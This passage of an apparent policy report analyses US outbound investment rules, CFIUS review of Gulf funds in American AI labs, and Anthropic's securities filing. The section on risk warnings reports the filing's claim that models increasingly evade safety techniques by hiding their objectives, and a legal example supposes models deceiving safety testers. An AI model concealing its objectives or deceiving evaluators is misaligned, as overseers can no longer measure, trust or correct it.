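American investors may still buy shares in Zhipu and MiniMax because Part 850 exempts publicly traded securities. Until December 2025, it was unclear whether the exemption covered cornerstone investors, who agree before a company lists to buy a block of shares in the listing. Their money goes to the company itself.

On 23 December 2025, the Treasury issued guidance on when its outbound investment rule exempts purchases of publicly traded shares. Simpson Thacher's *New Treasury Guidance Clarifies Publicly Traded Securities Exception To Outbound Rule* (2026) explains that a purchase is exempt if the shares are trading when the investor acquires them, even if the investor signed the agreement earlier. Zhipu listed 16 days after the guidance and MiniMax the day after that. Together they raised almost $1.2 billion, any part of which the guidance allowed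 Americans to supply. The total was enough to rent the computing for eight training runs of 10^26 operations.

Later share sales by a listed company are exempt too, if the new shares are the same class as those already trading. Bonds that convert only into listed shares are also exempt. An American shareholder may nominate a director if all similar shareholders have that right, but a right to appoint one would end the exemption.

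American banks face tighter limits than their clients. They may advise on a listing, since Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2026) notes that underwriting services alone are not covered transactions. But the guidance does not exempt a bank that buys shares before trading begins in order to resell them. The COINS Act will exempt these temporary purchases once the Treasury issues its new regulations.

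A Chinese laboratory can lose access to American venture funds while it is small, then raise American money again once it is large enough to list on a stock exchange. The US government could close this route for particular companies by using a tool Bauerle Danzman points to, a separate list of Chinese military-industrial companies whose traded securities Americans may not buy. She advises a higher bar for such bans because other investors can easily replace passive money. Stock markets outside the United States were worth about $63 trillion in 2023.

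### Results of Chinese laboratories

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights trailed the best public closed models by about three months. That model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot, one of the companies the NDRC had told to refuse American money. The best American open model, from Amazon, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

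A gap of three months would be surprising if the outbound rule had badly damaged Chinese training, but it doesn't prove that the rule had no effect, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without it. The comparison also leaves out the stronger models that American laboratories have not released. Chinese developers may also have saved money by learning from American models, a practice that Washington moved against in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*.

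Chip controls complicate the comparison most. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained V3 and its reasoning model R1 on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the first controls.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory could afford 100,000 chips but obtain only 60,000. If investment limits blocked a fifth of its money, it could still afford 80,000 chips and would still train on 60,000. The chip controls may therefore have hidden the effect of the investment limits. They may also have slowed Chinese laboratories in ways an observer could mistake for a shortage of capital.

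### What the limits may have cost Chinese developers

The case that outbound limits matter depends mainly on the contacts and standing that American investors provide, which worried the Treasury. Emily Weinstein, who worked on the CSET study, told KrASIA that "Chinese AI companies are going to find the money" with or without Americans. She considered name recognition the more important benefit. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) also found that American venture firms helped Chinese companies hire staff and meet industry partners. Tencent can provide much of the same help inside China, but it is less useful to a start-up that wants customers or researchers in California.

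Research on the opposite restriction supports this argument. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* reviews evidence on American limits on foreign investors in the United States. Those limits disrupted investor networks and harmed domestic investors as well as the foreign ones they targeted. If Chinese networks work in a similar way, a company that loses one American fund could also lose some of its Chinese backers.

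*The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a wider effect that has spread through the investment chain since January 2025, including among the institutions that supply venture funds with money. A pension fund that wants to avoid legal trouble may stay away from any manager with Chinese AI holdings, even one whose deals Part 850 allows.

The American withdrawal probably hurt young companies most. Early-stage funding for Chinese AI companies fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, by Tng and George's count, while funding for mature companies held up better. American investors had concentrated on the early stages, with 91% of the deals in CSET's sample at venture stages such as angel and seed rounds. DeepSeek and Moonshot succeeded, so their fundraising is not evidence about laboratories that closed, or never opened, for lack of a first investor. But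 the slump in early-stage funding began well before the rule, and American withdrawal can explain only part of it.

Exits have also become harder, at least in New York. WeRide, a self-driving car developer, raised only $120 million there in October 2024 at a valuation of $4.3 billion. Investors who doubt they can sell their shares later will pay less for them now. But Hong Kong has replaced much of the New York market. Zhipu, MiniMax and two chip designers raised $2.4 billion in Hong Kong within eight days in January 2026.

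The largest potential loss from the American withdrawal is funding for mature laboratories. Private AI investment in the United States is more than ten times China's, according to KrASIA, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round, about four times DeepSeek's record round. American growth funds might have narrowed that gap, and Chinese investors have not provided money on that scale. A Chinese laboratory would struggle to spend such sums on computing power while chips are scarce. If Washington relaxed its chip controls or Chinese chipmakers caught up, the lack of American capital could begin to limit training.

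## Gulf state investors in American AI firms and the limits of CFIUS

While American venture funds were withdrawing from Chinese AI, state-backed Gulf investors were buying into American AI. MGX, an investment firm that Abu Dhabi launched in 2024, owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and HUMAIN, backed by Saudi Arabia's state fund, has invested in xAI. CFIUS can stop many foreign investments or attach conditions to them, but its powers depend on how much influence the investor gains over the company. An investor can supply billions of dollars and gain very little influence.

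### Which stakes CFIUS can review

CFIUS works under Section 721, which Congress added to the Defense Production Act in 1988. It can review any merger, acquisition or takeover that could give a foreign person control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses it. Under eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, that power can come from a dominant minority of the votes, board seats, a special share or a contract.

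Since a reform in 2018, CFIUS can also review smaller stakes in "TID" businesses, which work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. Under FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, a stake in such a business is open to review if it gives the investor any of these rights:

- access to material technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, a place there as an observer, or the right to nominate a director
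- involvement in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares

CFIUS can review a stake only if it brings control or at least one of the listed rights, however large the sum. A small stake can qualify, as in an official example in eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* of a 4% stake with the right to observe board meetings.

A frontier laboratory may be a TID business because of its data alone, since it stores many Americans' private conversations with its chatbot. MLex (2026) reports that CFIUS investigators are sceptical of foreign access to sensitive personal data whether or not AI is involved.

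A Gulf fund could buy $5 billion of Anthropic's shares without telling CFIUS, as long as it gained neither control nor any of the listed rights. American investment in China faces a stricter rule, because Part 850 covers even passive purchases of shares that aren't publicly traded.

### When the parties must file

Filing with CFIUS is usually voluntary, but it is mandatory when a state-backed investor takes a substantial interest in a TID business. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* defines a substantial interest as at least 25% of the votes. An investor counts as state-backed if a single foreign state holds at least 49% of its votes. The parties must file at least 30 days before the deal closes.

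A government cannot avoid the test by adding layers of companies. In an example from FindLaw, a foreign government owns 75% of a company that owns 51% of the investor. The regulations treat a parent company as owning all of its subsidiary, so the government's stake in the investor counts as 75%. Multiplying the two percentages would have given 38%, which is below the threshold.

The 25% test hardly matters for the leading laboratories. At the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic's $65 billion round, a quarter of the company would cost about $240 billion. A fund that bought the entire round would own less than 7%.

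Filing can also be compulsory for a much smaller stake if it gives the investor control or one of the listed rights in a business that develops a critical technology, and the business would need an export licence to send that technology to the investor. When the parties work out whether a licence would be needed, they must ignore most of the exceptions that would let the business export without one.

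Foreign states can also invest in American AI firms through American venture funds. If a Gulf state becomes a limited partner in a fund with an American general partner, the fund's own investments usually need no mandatory CFIUS filing. Under eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds*, the state may sit on the fund's advisory board if certain conditions hold. But if the fund gives the state technical information about a company with critical technology, the state may have to file for its own indirect stake in that company.

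### From review to presidential order

The parties can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice. For a notice, CFIUS has 45 days for a review and another 45 for an investigation if it still has concerns. It can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. If it refers the deal to the president, he has 15 days to decide.

Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) reports that parties filed 207 notices in 2025 and that CFIUS investigated 114 of them. Parties withdrew 61 notices, mostly after CFIUS had warned them of a risk, and refiled 51. They abandoned the other ten deals, seven of them because CFIUS found no remedy or proposed one they would not accept. CFIUS cleared 15 notices on conditions, and only two ended in a presidential prohibition, so most of its influence comes through negotiation.

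The conditions may bar certain people from certain posts or require a security officer to approve visits by foreign nationals. The 2025 report also mentions proxy agreements for the first time. Under such an agreement, a foreign investor hands its governance rights to someone CFIUS accepts but keeps the economic benefit of its shares. If CFIUS applied this remedy to a Gulf fund's stake in an AI laboratory, the fund would lose its influence over the laboratory without withdrawing any of its money.

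CFIUS can examine an unfiled deal at any time, even years after closing. Its staff identified thousands of such deals in 2025, looked closely at 90, opened inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. Investors with a sensitive stake have a reason to file voluntarily, because a cleared deal gets a safe harbour, meaning that the government normally cannot reopen it. Investors from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) filed 61 notices from 2023 to 2025, one fewer than Japanese investors.

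### How long a forced sale can take

A president can order a foreign owner to sell, but the owner may not obey. In 2026, the Justice Department went to court for the first time to enforce such an order, in a case concerning Jupiter Systems, a Californian company whose video-wall equipment the US military uses. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought Jupiter in 2020 without telling CFIUS.

| Date | Event |
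|---|---|
| 2020 | Suirui buys Jupiter |
| March 2024 | CFIUS identifies the purchase for review |
| 8 July 2025 | President Trump orders Suirui to sell within 120 days |
| 9 February 2026 | The Justice Department sues |
| 26 May 2026 | A judge transfers control of Jupiter to a receiver |
| 17 June 2026 | The receiver reports that Jupiter will run out of cash by mid-July |

Suirui kept control for 322 days after the president's order. In September 2025 it asked for 90 more days, Cleary Gottlieb notes, and it obtained at least two extensions. According to the government's complaint, summarised in National Law Review's *Unsheathing its Sword* (2026), it then missed a deadline to set out the terms of a sale. Suirui argued that it was still trying to sell and that needing Chinese government approval had complicated the process.

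The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice’s First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) reports that both sides accepted that judges may not review the president's findings. Suirui's main defence was that CFIUS had denied it due process by giving it only a summary of the unclassified evidence. The judge allowed it to raise this defence but found that it had received enough information and several chances to respond. Freshfields' *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026) adds that the government did not have to prove misconduct, because the risk came from Suirui's control itself.

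Even then, the receiver only took over running the company. Suirui still owned it in July 2026, and its appeal was pending. Loyaan Egal, a lawyer quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Jupiter's Descent, The Wire China* (2026), was not surprised by the delay: "When anything is the first, it's usually not going to be the quickest." Later cases should move faster now that one court has accepted the procedure.

Fines have added little pressure. CFIUS lists two penalties from 2023 for missed divestment deadlines, for $100,000 and $200,000.

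These delays are long compared with AI training runs. In 322 days, a laboratory with 25,000 H100s could finish two training runs of 10^26 operations and most of another. But Suirui owned all of Jupiter and resisted the order. A fund with a small stake in a popular laboratory would find buyers much more easily.

### Whether a frontier model is a critical technology

"Critical technologies" is a legal category, and being powerful is not enough to place a model in it. eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* lists military goods and some items on the Commerce Department's export control list. The category also includes "emerging and foundational technologies" that the department controls under Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix “Emerging” and “Foundational” Technologies Distinction* explains.

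President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have created a control-list entry for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to the Harvard Law Review. After that, no entry specifically covered frontier models, although a laboratory could still own other controlled technology.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department relied partly on its power to set interim controls under Section 1758. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this power before.

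If the order was valid, the two models probably became critical technologies under the CFIUS rules. Because the licence requirement applied to every country, almost any foreign investor gaining a board seat or technical information from Anthropic would then have had to file in advance. This is an inference from reading the two laws together, since the order concerned exports.

There are good arguments against it. Section 1758, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, calls for a regular interagency process to identify such technologies. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the June order had no interagency review and needed none. If Section 1758 does require that process first, the models may never have qualified.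 Mayer Brown also calls it novel to treat a model, or remote access to one, as something the department can control. An Anthropic customer sued to overturn the order.

The question soon became less pressing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and said that exports no longer needed a licence (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The controls also came too late to affect MGX's latest purchase of Anthropic shares, which was public by 1 June. For compulsory filing, a technology's status is fixed on an early date, such as when a binding agreement is signed, so later controls do not change it.

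The June order may still matter for future deals. The Commerce Department could issue a similar one before a funding round, and if courts accepted its reasoning, foreign investors who wanted a board seat or technical information would have to file. But investors who wanted neither could still buy shares without filing.

### Rain AI and Cerebras

CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so most of what the public knows about its AI decisions comes from companies and the press. The two best-known cases involving Gulf investors concern chip designers.

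Prosperity7, the venture arm of Saudi Arabia's state oil company Aramco, led a $25 million funding round in 2022 for Rain AI, a Californian start-up that was designing energy-efficient AI chips. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was an early backer. In November 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had made Prosperity7 sell its shares after a CFIUS review. Grep VC, an American venture firm, bought them.

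Rain AI lost a wealthy shareholder that might have funded later rounds, but it kept the original investment. CFIUS can cut a start-up's funding more directly by blocking a purchase of new shares before it closes.

Cerebras, which makes very large AI chips, agreed to sell $335 million of shares to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. The two companies notified CFIUS of the deal. According to the prospectus that Cerebras published in September 2024, they then changed the deal so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares. They argued that CFIUS had no authority over such a purchase and asked to withdraw their notice.

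CFIUS cleared the investment on 31 March 2025. It gave no public reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much the loss of voting rights mattered. The legal argument also has limits, because a shareholder without votes can still receive technical information or a board seat.

Reuters reported in October 2024 that Cerebras would probably postpone its stock market listing because of the delay in CFIUS's review of G42's investment. A slow review can therefore hold up funds from other investors whom CFIUS does not want to block, which gives the committee more bargaining power than the foreign stake alone would.

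But CFIUS could do little about G42's purchases from Cerebras, because ordinary sales are not investments. G42 supplied 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024. A foreign state that cannot buy a company's shares may still finance it by buying its products. Export controls can stop some of those sales, particularly of chips that leave the country.

### MGX and the passive route

MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024 and xAI's $6 billion round that December. It also took part in Anthropic's $65 billion round in 2026, and Semafor describes that investment as adding to an existing stake. The published totals do not show how much MGX contributed, and no CFIUS review of these purchases appears to be public. G42 founded MGX with Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX too.

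Such a fund can invest heavily and stay passive because the laboratories are valued so highly. If MGX had supplied $5 billion of Anthropic's round, it would own about 0.5% of the company, too little to expect a board seat. The same $5 billion would pay for a tenth of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, or rent the computing for about 36 training runs of 10^26 operations.

A fund can make its investment passive by agreeing in the contract to take no board or observer seat, receive only financial information and stay out of decisions about technology and data. It can still vote its shares, since ordinary voting does not by itself make a small stake reviewable. Because review depends on the rights that come with the shares, a laboratory can accept a large investment while granting the fund very few rights.

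A fund may influence a laboratory without holding any formal right. A laboratory that hopes to raise another $5 billion next year has a reason to keep its current investor content. CFIUS could act if it found an informal arrangement that amounted to control, but an unspoken hope of future money would be weak evidence of one. Investors who plan to stay for many rounds are therefore harder to screen than they appear to be under the regulations.

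### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic tried for a time to screen its own investors. Semafor reports that it first ruled out money from the Gulf on national security and moral grounds, but later reversed that decision.

The early policy had exceptions. In March 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold most of its Anthropic shares. CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for security reasons, but a Mubadala company bought the largest part. The money went to FTX's creditors, so it did not pay for any training.

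In July 2025 WIRED reported on a memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Amodei accepted that this would probably enrich dictators. He argued that staying at the frontier would be much harder without the region's large supply of capital, and that the company could limit the danger by taking purely financial investments. He also acknowledged that the prospect of future investment could give the investors some soft power.

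Anthropic is stricter about China than about the Gulf. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, said that since September 2025 the company has refused to serve businesses anywhere in the world if owners based in restricted regions such as China hold a majority stake. This rule limits who may use the models and costs Anthropic some sales. Refusing Gulf investors would have reduced its training budget while OpenAI and xAI were taking money from MGX.

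Competition between AI companies makes it hard for one company to screen its own investors. If Anthropic had turned MGX away, the fund could have bought more shares in a rival, and total spending on training might have been no lower. A rule that covered all American laboratories would prevent a company that refused an investor from losing the money to an American rival, but the money could still go to laboratories in other countries.

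### A faster route for known investors

In February 2025, President Trump's America First Investment Policy directed CFIUS to create a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries. The Treasury announced a pilot that May and invited some of the most frequent filers to answer a long questionnaire. CFIUS can then study an investor once, in advance, and spend less time on each later deal. A Treasury official expected the programme to begin in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

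The Treasury Department proposed conditions of entry in February 2026, in its *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). An investor would need to have filed at least three separate deals with CFIUS in three years and expect to file another within twelve months. It would be excluded if it had seriously breached CFIUS rules in the last five years, if the government of an adversary country such as China held more than 10% of it, or if one of its directors was a citizen of such a country. Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) notes that the criteria are not limited to particular countries, so investors from the UAE can apply.

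Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee see the pilot programme as a favour to the UAE. Their *American National Security for Sale* lists ten decisions that benefited the UAE after people and companies close to its government invested in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, World Liberty Financial. Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. In May 2025, World Liberty announced that MGX would use its digital currency to invest $2 billion in the exchange Binance. The Treasury announced the pilot less than a week after that deal, though the UAE had reportedly long lobbied for faster approvals.

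The report also criticises the Cerebras clearance. US intelligence agencies had reportedly found that G42 supplied American technology that China used to improve its missiles. G42 promised to give up its Chinese holdings, but the report cites press accounts that G42 moved them to another Abu Dhabi investment firm.

The timing is suspicious but does not prove that money bought either decision, and the report only raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. Trump had ordered a fast track in February 2025, so the idea cannot have come from the May deal, though Sheikh Tahnoon's January investment did come before the order. The dispute continued in July 2026, when the Commerce Department promised to look favourably on applications to send AI chips to MGX and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that Lutnick testify, as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reported.

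The administration defends the programme on grounds of efficiency. The Treasury Department points out that CFIUS approved more than 90% of the deals it reviewed over the past five years, about 70% of them in the first phase. On this view, much of the work delays deals that the government will accept anyway. The department also states that participation does not guarantee any particular outcome, and that checking an investor's independence from foreign adversaries will be central to the programme.

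The draft conditions would exclude an investor that knowingly uses equipment from companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei. The Senate report alleges that G42 built its infrastructure with Huawei's help, so G42 might fail this test. But investors choose which related companies to include, and the equipment test applies only to those companies, so MGX could apply without G42.

The fast track would probably add little to the money available for training, because passive investments already fall outside CFIUS review. A quicker review would mainly help investors who want a board seat or technical information, so it would more likely let friendly governments obtain more influence for the same money.

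### Could CFIUS refuse money because it speeds up training?

An administration that wanted to slow AI development might ask CFIUS to stop a Gulf fund from investing in an American AI firm because the money would pay for further development. But CFIUS has no jurisdiction over passive stakes, so it has the least authority over investments that supply money without giving the investor influence.

If the fund also wanted a board seat, CFIUS could review the deal, but it would still have to show that the danger came from the investor. CFIUS must base its decisions on an analysis of the threat, vulnerabilities and consequences "related to the transaction", and the president needs credible evidence of a threat to national security to block a deal. In the Suirui order, Trump found that the Chinese owner "might take action" that would harm security. When an investor's money only speeds up training,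 the American laboratory takes the worrying action, and it would do the same with an American investor's money.

The president must also find that other laws do not protect the country well enough. The June order against Anthropic would weaken that finding because it showed that the government can restrict a dangerous model through export controls. The administration could answer that export controls govern who may use a model and do not slow its training.

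CFIUS's guidance does not support such a refusal. In July 2026 it published the eight kinds of risk it most often finds: critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, information security, personal data, product integrity, proximity to sensitive sites, supply assurance and technology transfer. These concern what a foreign owner could learn, damage or withhold, not the pace of AI development. However, the list covers only common risks and does not limit what the law allows.

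Judges would be unlikely to overturn a presidential order on its merits. O'Melveny's *A New Paradigm for CFIUS* (2025) points out that neither the statute nor the regulations define national security, and that courts cannot review the substance of a decision. A president who declared that faster training threatened national security would have a good chance of winning in court, provided the deal was within CFIUS's powers and the parties received a fair process. An investor with no control and none of the listed rights would have a much better case, because it could argue that the law did not cover its purchase.

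CFIUS could also clear a deal on conditions that affect training. It may impose terms on any party to a deal, including the American company, so it could in principle require a laboratory to pass safety tests before spending the new money. It would have to present the terms as a remedy for a security risk in the deal, but O'Melveny's account of the Japanese company Nippon Steel's 2025 purchase of U.S. Steel shows how loosely it has applied that limit. The terms included an $11 billion investment commitment and a special share that gave the US government a say in some decisions. However, the government used its bargaining power there to obtain more investment, and its policy towards allied money in AI is similar.

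Congress has amended Section 721 several times and could do so again to give CFIUS clear authority to review every large state-backed investment in a frontier laboratory, even one that carries no board seat or access to information. Sovereign wealth funds could then no longer avoid review by investing passively. American investors would be unaffected, however, and could replace much of the money CFIUS blocked. If a Gulf fund had offered $5 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round, CFIUS had blocked it, and other investors had replaced $4 billion, the company would have raised about 1.5% less.

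## What Anthropic's securities filing shows investors and regulators

CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so a laboratory can take billions of dollars from a foreign state without the public learning the terms. By contrast, a company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file its accounts, main contracts and risks with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them. In autumn 2026 Anthropic became the first leading American AI laboratory to make such a filing as a company in its own right.

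The document is a Form S-1, the registration statement for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft, but gave no price or number of shares. It published the first full version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Amendment No. 1 followed on 2 November and added third-quarter results. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November.

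### What the law makes a company publish

Disclosure depends mainly on whether a fact is material. The Supreme Court held in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976) that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The SEC's Regulation S-K also requires a company to describe the main risks of owning its shares and to explain its results, the trends it knows about and the cash it will need to meet its commitments. The company must attach any contract on which its business substantially depends.

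Companies may black out immaterial contract terms that they keep confidential. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits and used this rule heavily, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The company blacked out chip prices, the revenue targets that govern Google's funding and the capacity targets that govern Amazon's.

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a false or misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive. Suppose someone bought Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83 and sued over a serious misstatement when the shares were worth $60. The buyer could claim $23 a share, unless the company showed that something else had caused the fall. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they prove that they investigated carefully.

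This liability makes a registration statement more reliable than a press release. It also makes the statement longer, because every warning helps protect the company against a later claim. But a warning can also mislead. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company for describing a security failure as a mere possibility when it had already discovered one. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that had caught its models deceiving safety testers would risk a lawsuit if it described such deception only as something that might happen.

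The SEC reviews the quality of the disclosure, not the merits of the business. It can delay an offering by asking questions and block one whose documents are misleading, but it cannot block one because the developer's training is dangerous.

### Revenue, losses and the price of computing in a hurry

Anthropic's revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, but its computing costs grew faster than revenue between the second and third quarters.

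| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to two items. One was $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The other was $5.0 billion of computing rented under short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than capacity booked years ahead.

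The short-term contracts are further evidence that Anthropic is short of chips rather than money. It paid a premium for immediate capacity while holding $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments.

The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion for the quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Most of it came from convertible notes. When Anthropic's value rises, the shares it owes the noteholders become more valuable, and under accounting rules it must record the increase as a loss. This also caused most of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year. These losses on the notes did not reduce the money available for training.

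### The $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The payments are due over about two decades. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months of 30 September, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

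The headline total combines firm promises with deals that Anthropic can leave. The main contracts differ considerably, as Sean and Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, show:

| Supplier | Amount | Final year | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious, uncorrected breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2036 | Only after a serious, uncorrected breach by Amazon |
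| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | After a breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

The three cloud contracts come to $276.2 billion, or 31% of the total. If Anthropic uses less capacity than it promised to buy from Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It would therefore still owe these payments if a government cut off its funding, and would have to find savings elsewhere, such as in staff or in contracts it can cancel.

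The SpaceX contracts are the least secure, since SpaceX can cancel them on the same terms. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX, whose subsidiary xAI is a competitor, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as Anthropic's entire computing bill for the third quarter.

Anthropic also expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on Google-designed chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, but left this estimate out of its table of obligations. If the $895.4 billion total also excludes it, the company plans to spend more than $1 trillion.

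Before the filing, outsiders could see only part of Anthropic's finances and computing commitments. In early September, Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) counted just over $180 billion of commitments in the company's own announcements and found no audited results. The total in the filing is almost five times as large, although Anthropic signed some of the deals after the preview. Analysts could learn more from the records of Anthropic's suppliers and investors, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes piecing together the company's finances from them.

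### Suppliers as lenders and owners

Google, Amazon and Broadcom sell Anthropic computing and also help it pay for it. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets revenue targets and other conditions. Amazon bought about $5 billion and will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. An outside regulator cannot tell how much growth each step requires, because the capacity targets are among the details that Anthropic blacked out.

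Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and will accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of deferred rent would grow to about $1.3 billion after three years. A rule that covered only share sales and cash loans could miss this credit.

Large shareholders have limited power over Anthropic. Google has agreed to hold no more than 14.99% of the company and Amazon no more than 12%, although each can waive its own limit. The seven founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the responsible development of AI and the people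 it affects against shareholders' profits.

Regulation S-K requires a company to name holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, so smaller owners can remain unnamed. When Anthropic was worth $2 trillion, 5% of the whole company would have cost $100 billion. A Gulf fund such as MGX could hold many billions of dollars of shares without reaching 5%, so the disclosure rules do little to close the gap that CFIUS leaves around passive state investors.

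### Warnings about AI and government

*Anthropic's risk factors include the end of humanity* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of the October version of its filing to risks. The company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could corrupt that work. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives. Anthropic warned that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

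In the amendment of 2 November, Anthropic added a warning that it might "imminently" reach the point at which AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The company defines that point in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety rules. The warning shows that securities law can lead companies to disclose safety information when it also matters to investors. But the warning as reported contains no measurements that an outsider could check.

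Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would limit the pace of AI progress only if its competitors did too. It also expects to lose to those competitors if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research. These passages may be the most useful in the filing for a regulator, because they explain the business reasons one developer will not slow down alone.

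The political risks include nationalisation and a dispute with the Pentagon. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to permit uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and drive away customers regardless of who won.

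### Visible spending and hidden training

The filing shows who supplies Anthropic's computing, roughly what it will cost, when the payments fall due and which contracts are hard to leave, but not what Anthropic will train. The $69.8 billion due within a year could rent the computing for about 500 training runs of 10^26 operations, for a single run 500 times as large, or for serving customers alone, and the table of commitments would look the same in each case.

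American accounting rules also require a company to report its total research and development expense, but that figure combines salaries with computing, and the company need not break it down by model. No SEC rule specifically requires a company to disclose the number of operations in a training run, its plans for the next model or the results of safety tests. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan voluntarily published his upper bound on training compute two weeks after the listing.

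Investors could reasonably argue that training compute is material, since the cost of building better models affects future profits, but materiality alone does not require Anthropic to disclose it. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners that silence is not fraud under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule unless it makes another statement misleading. A listed developer that never discusses how many operations its training runs use can therefore usually keep those figures secret.

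### SpaceX and OpenAI

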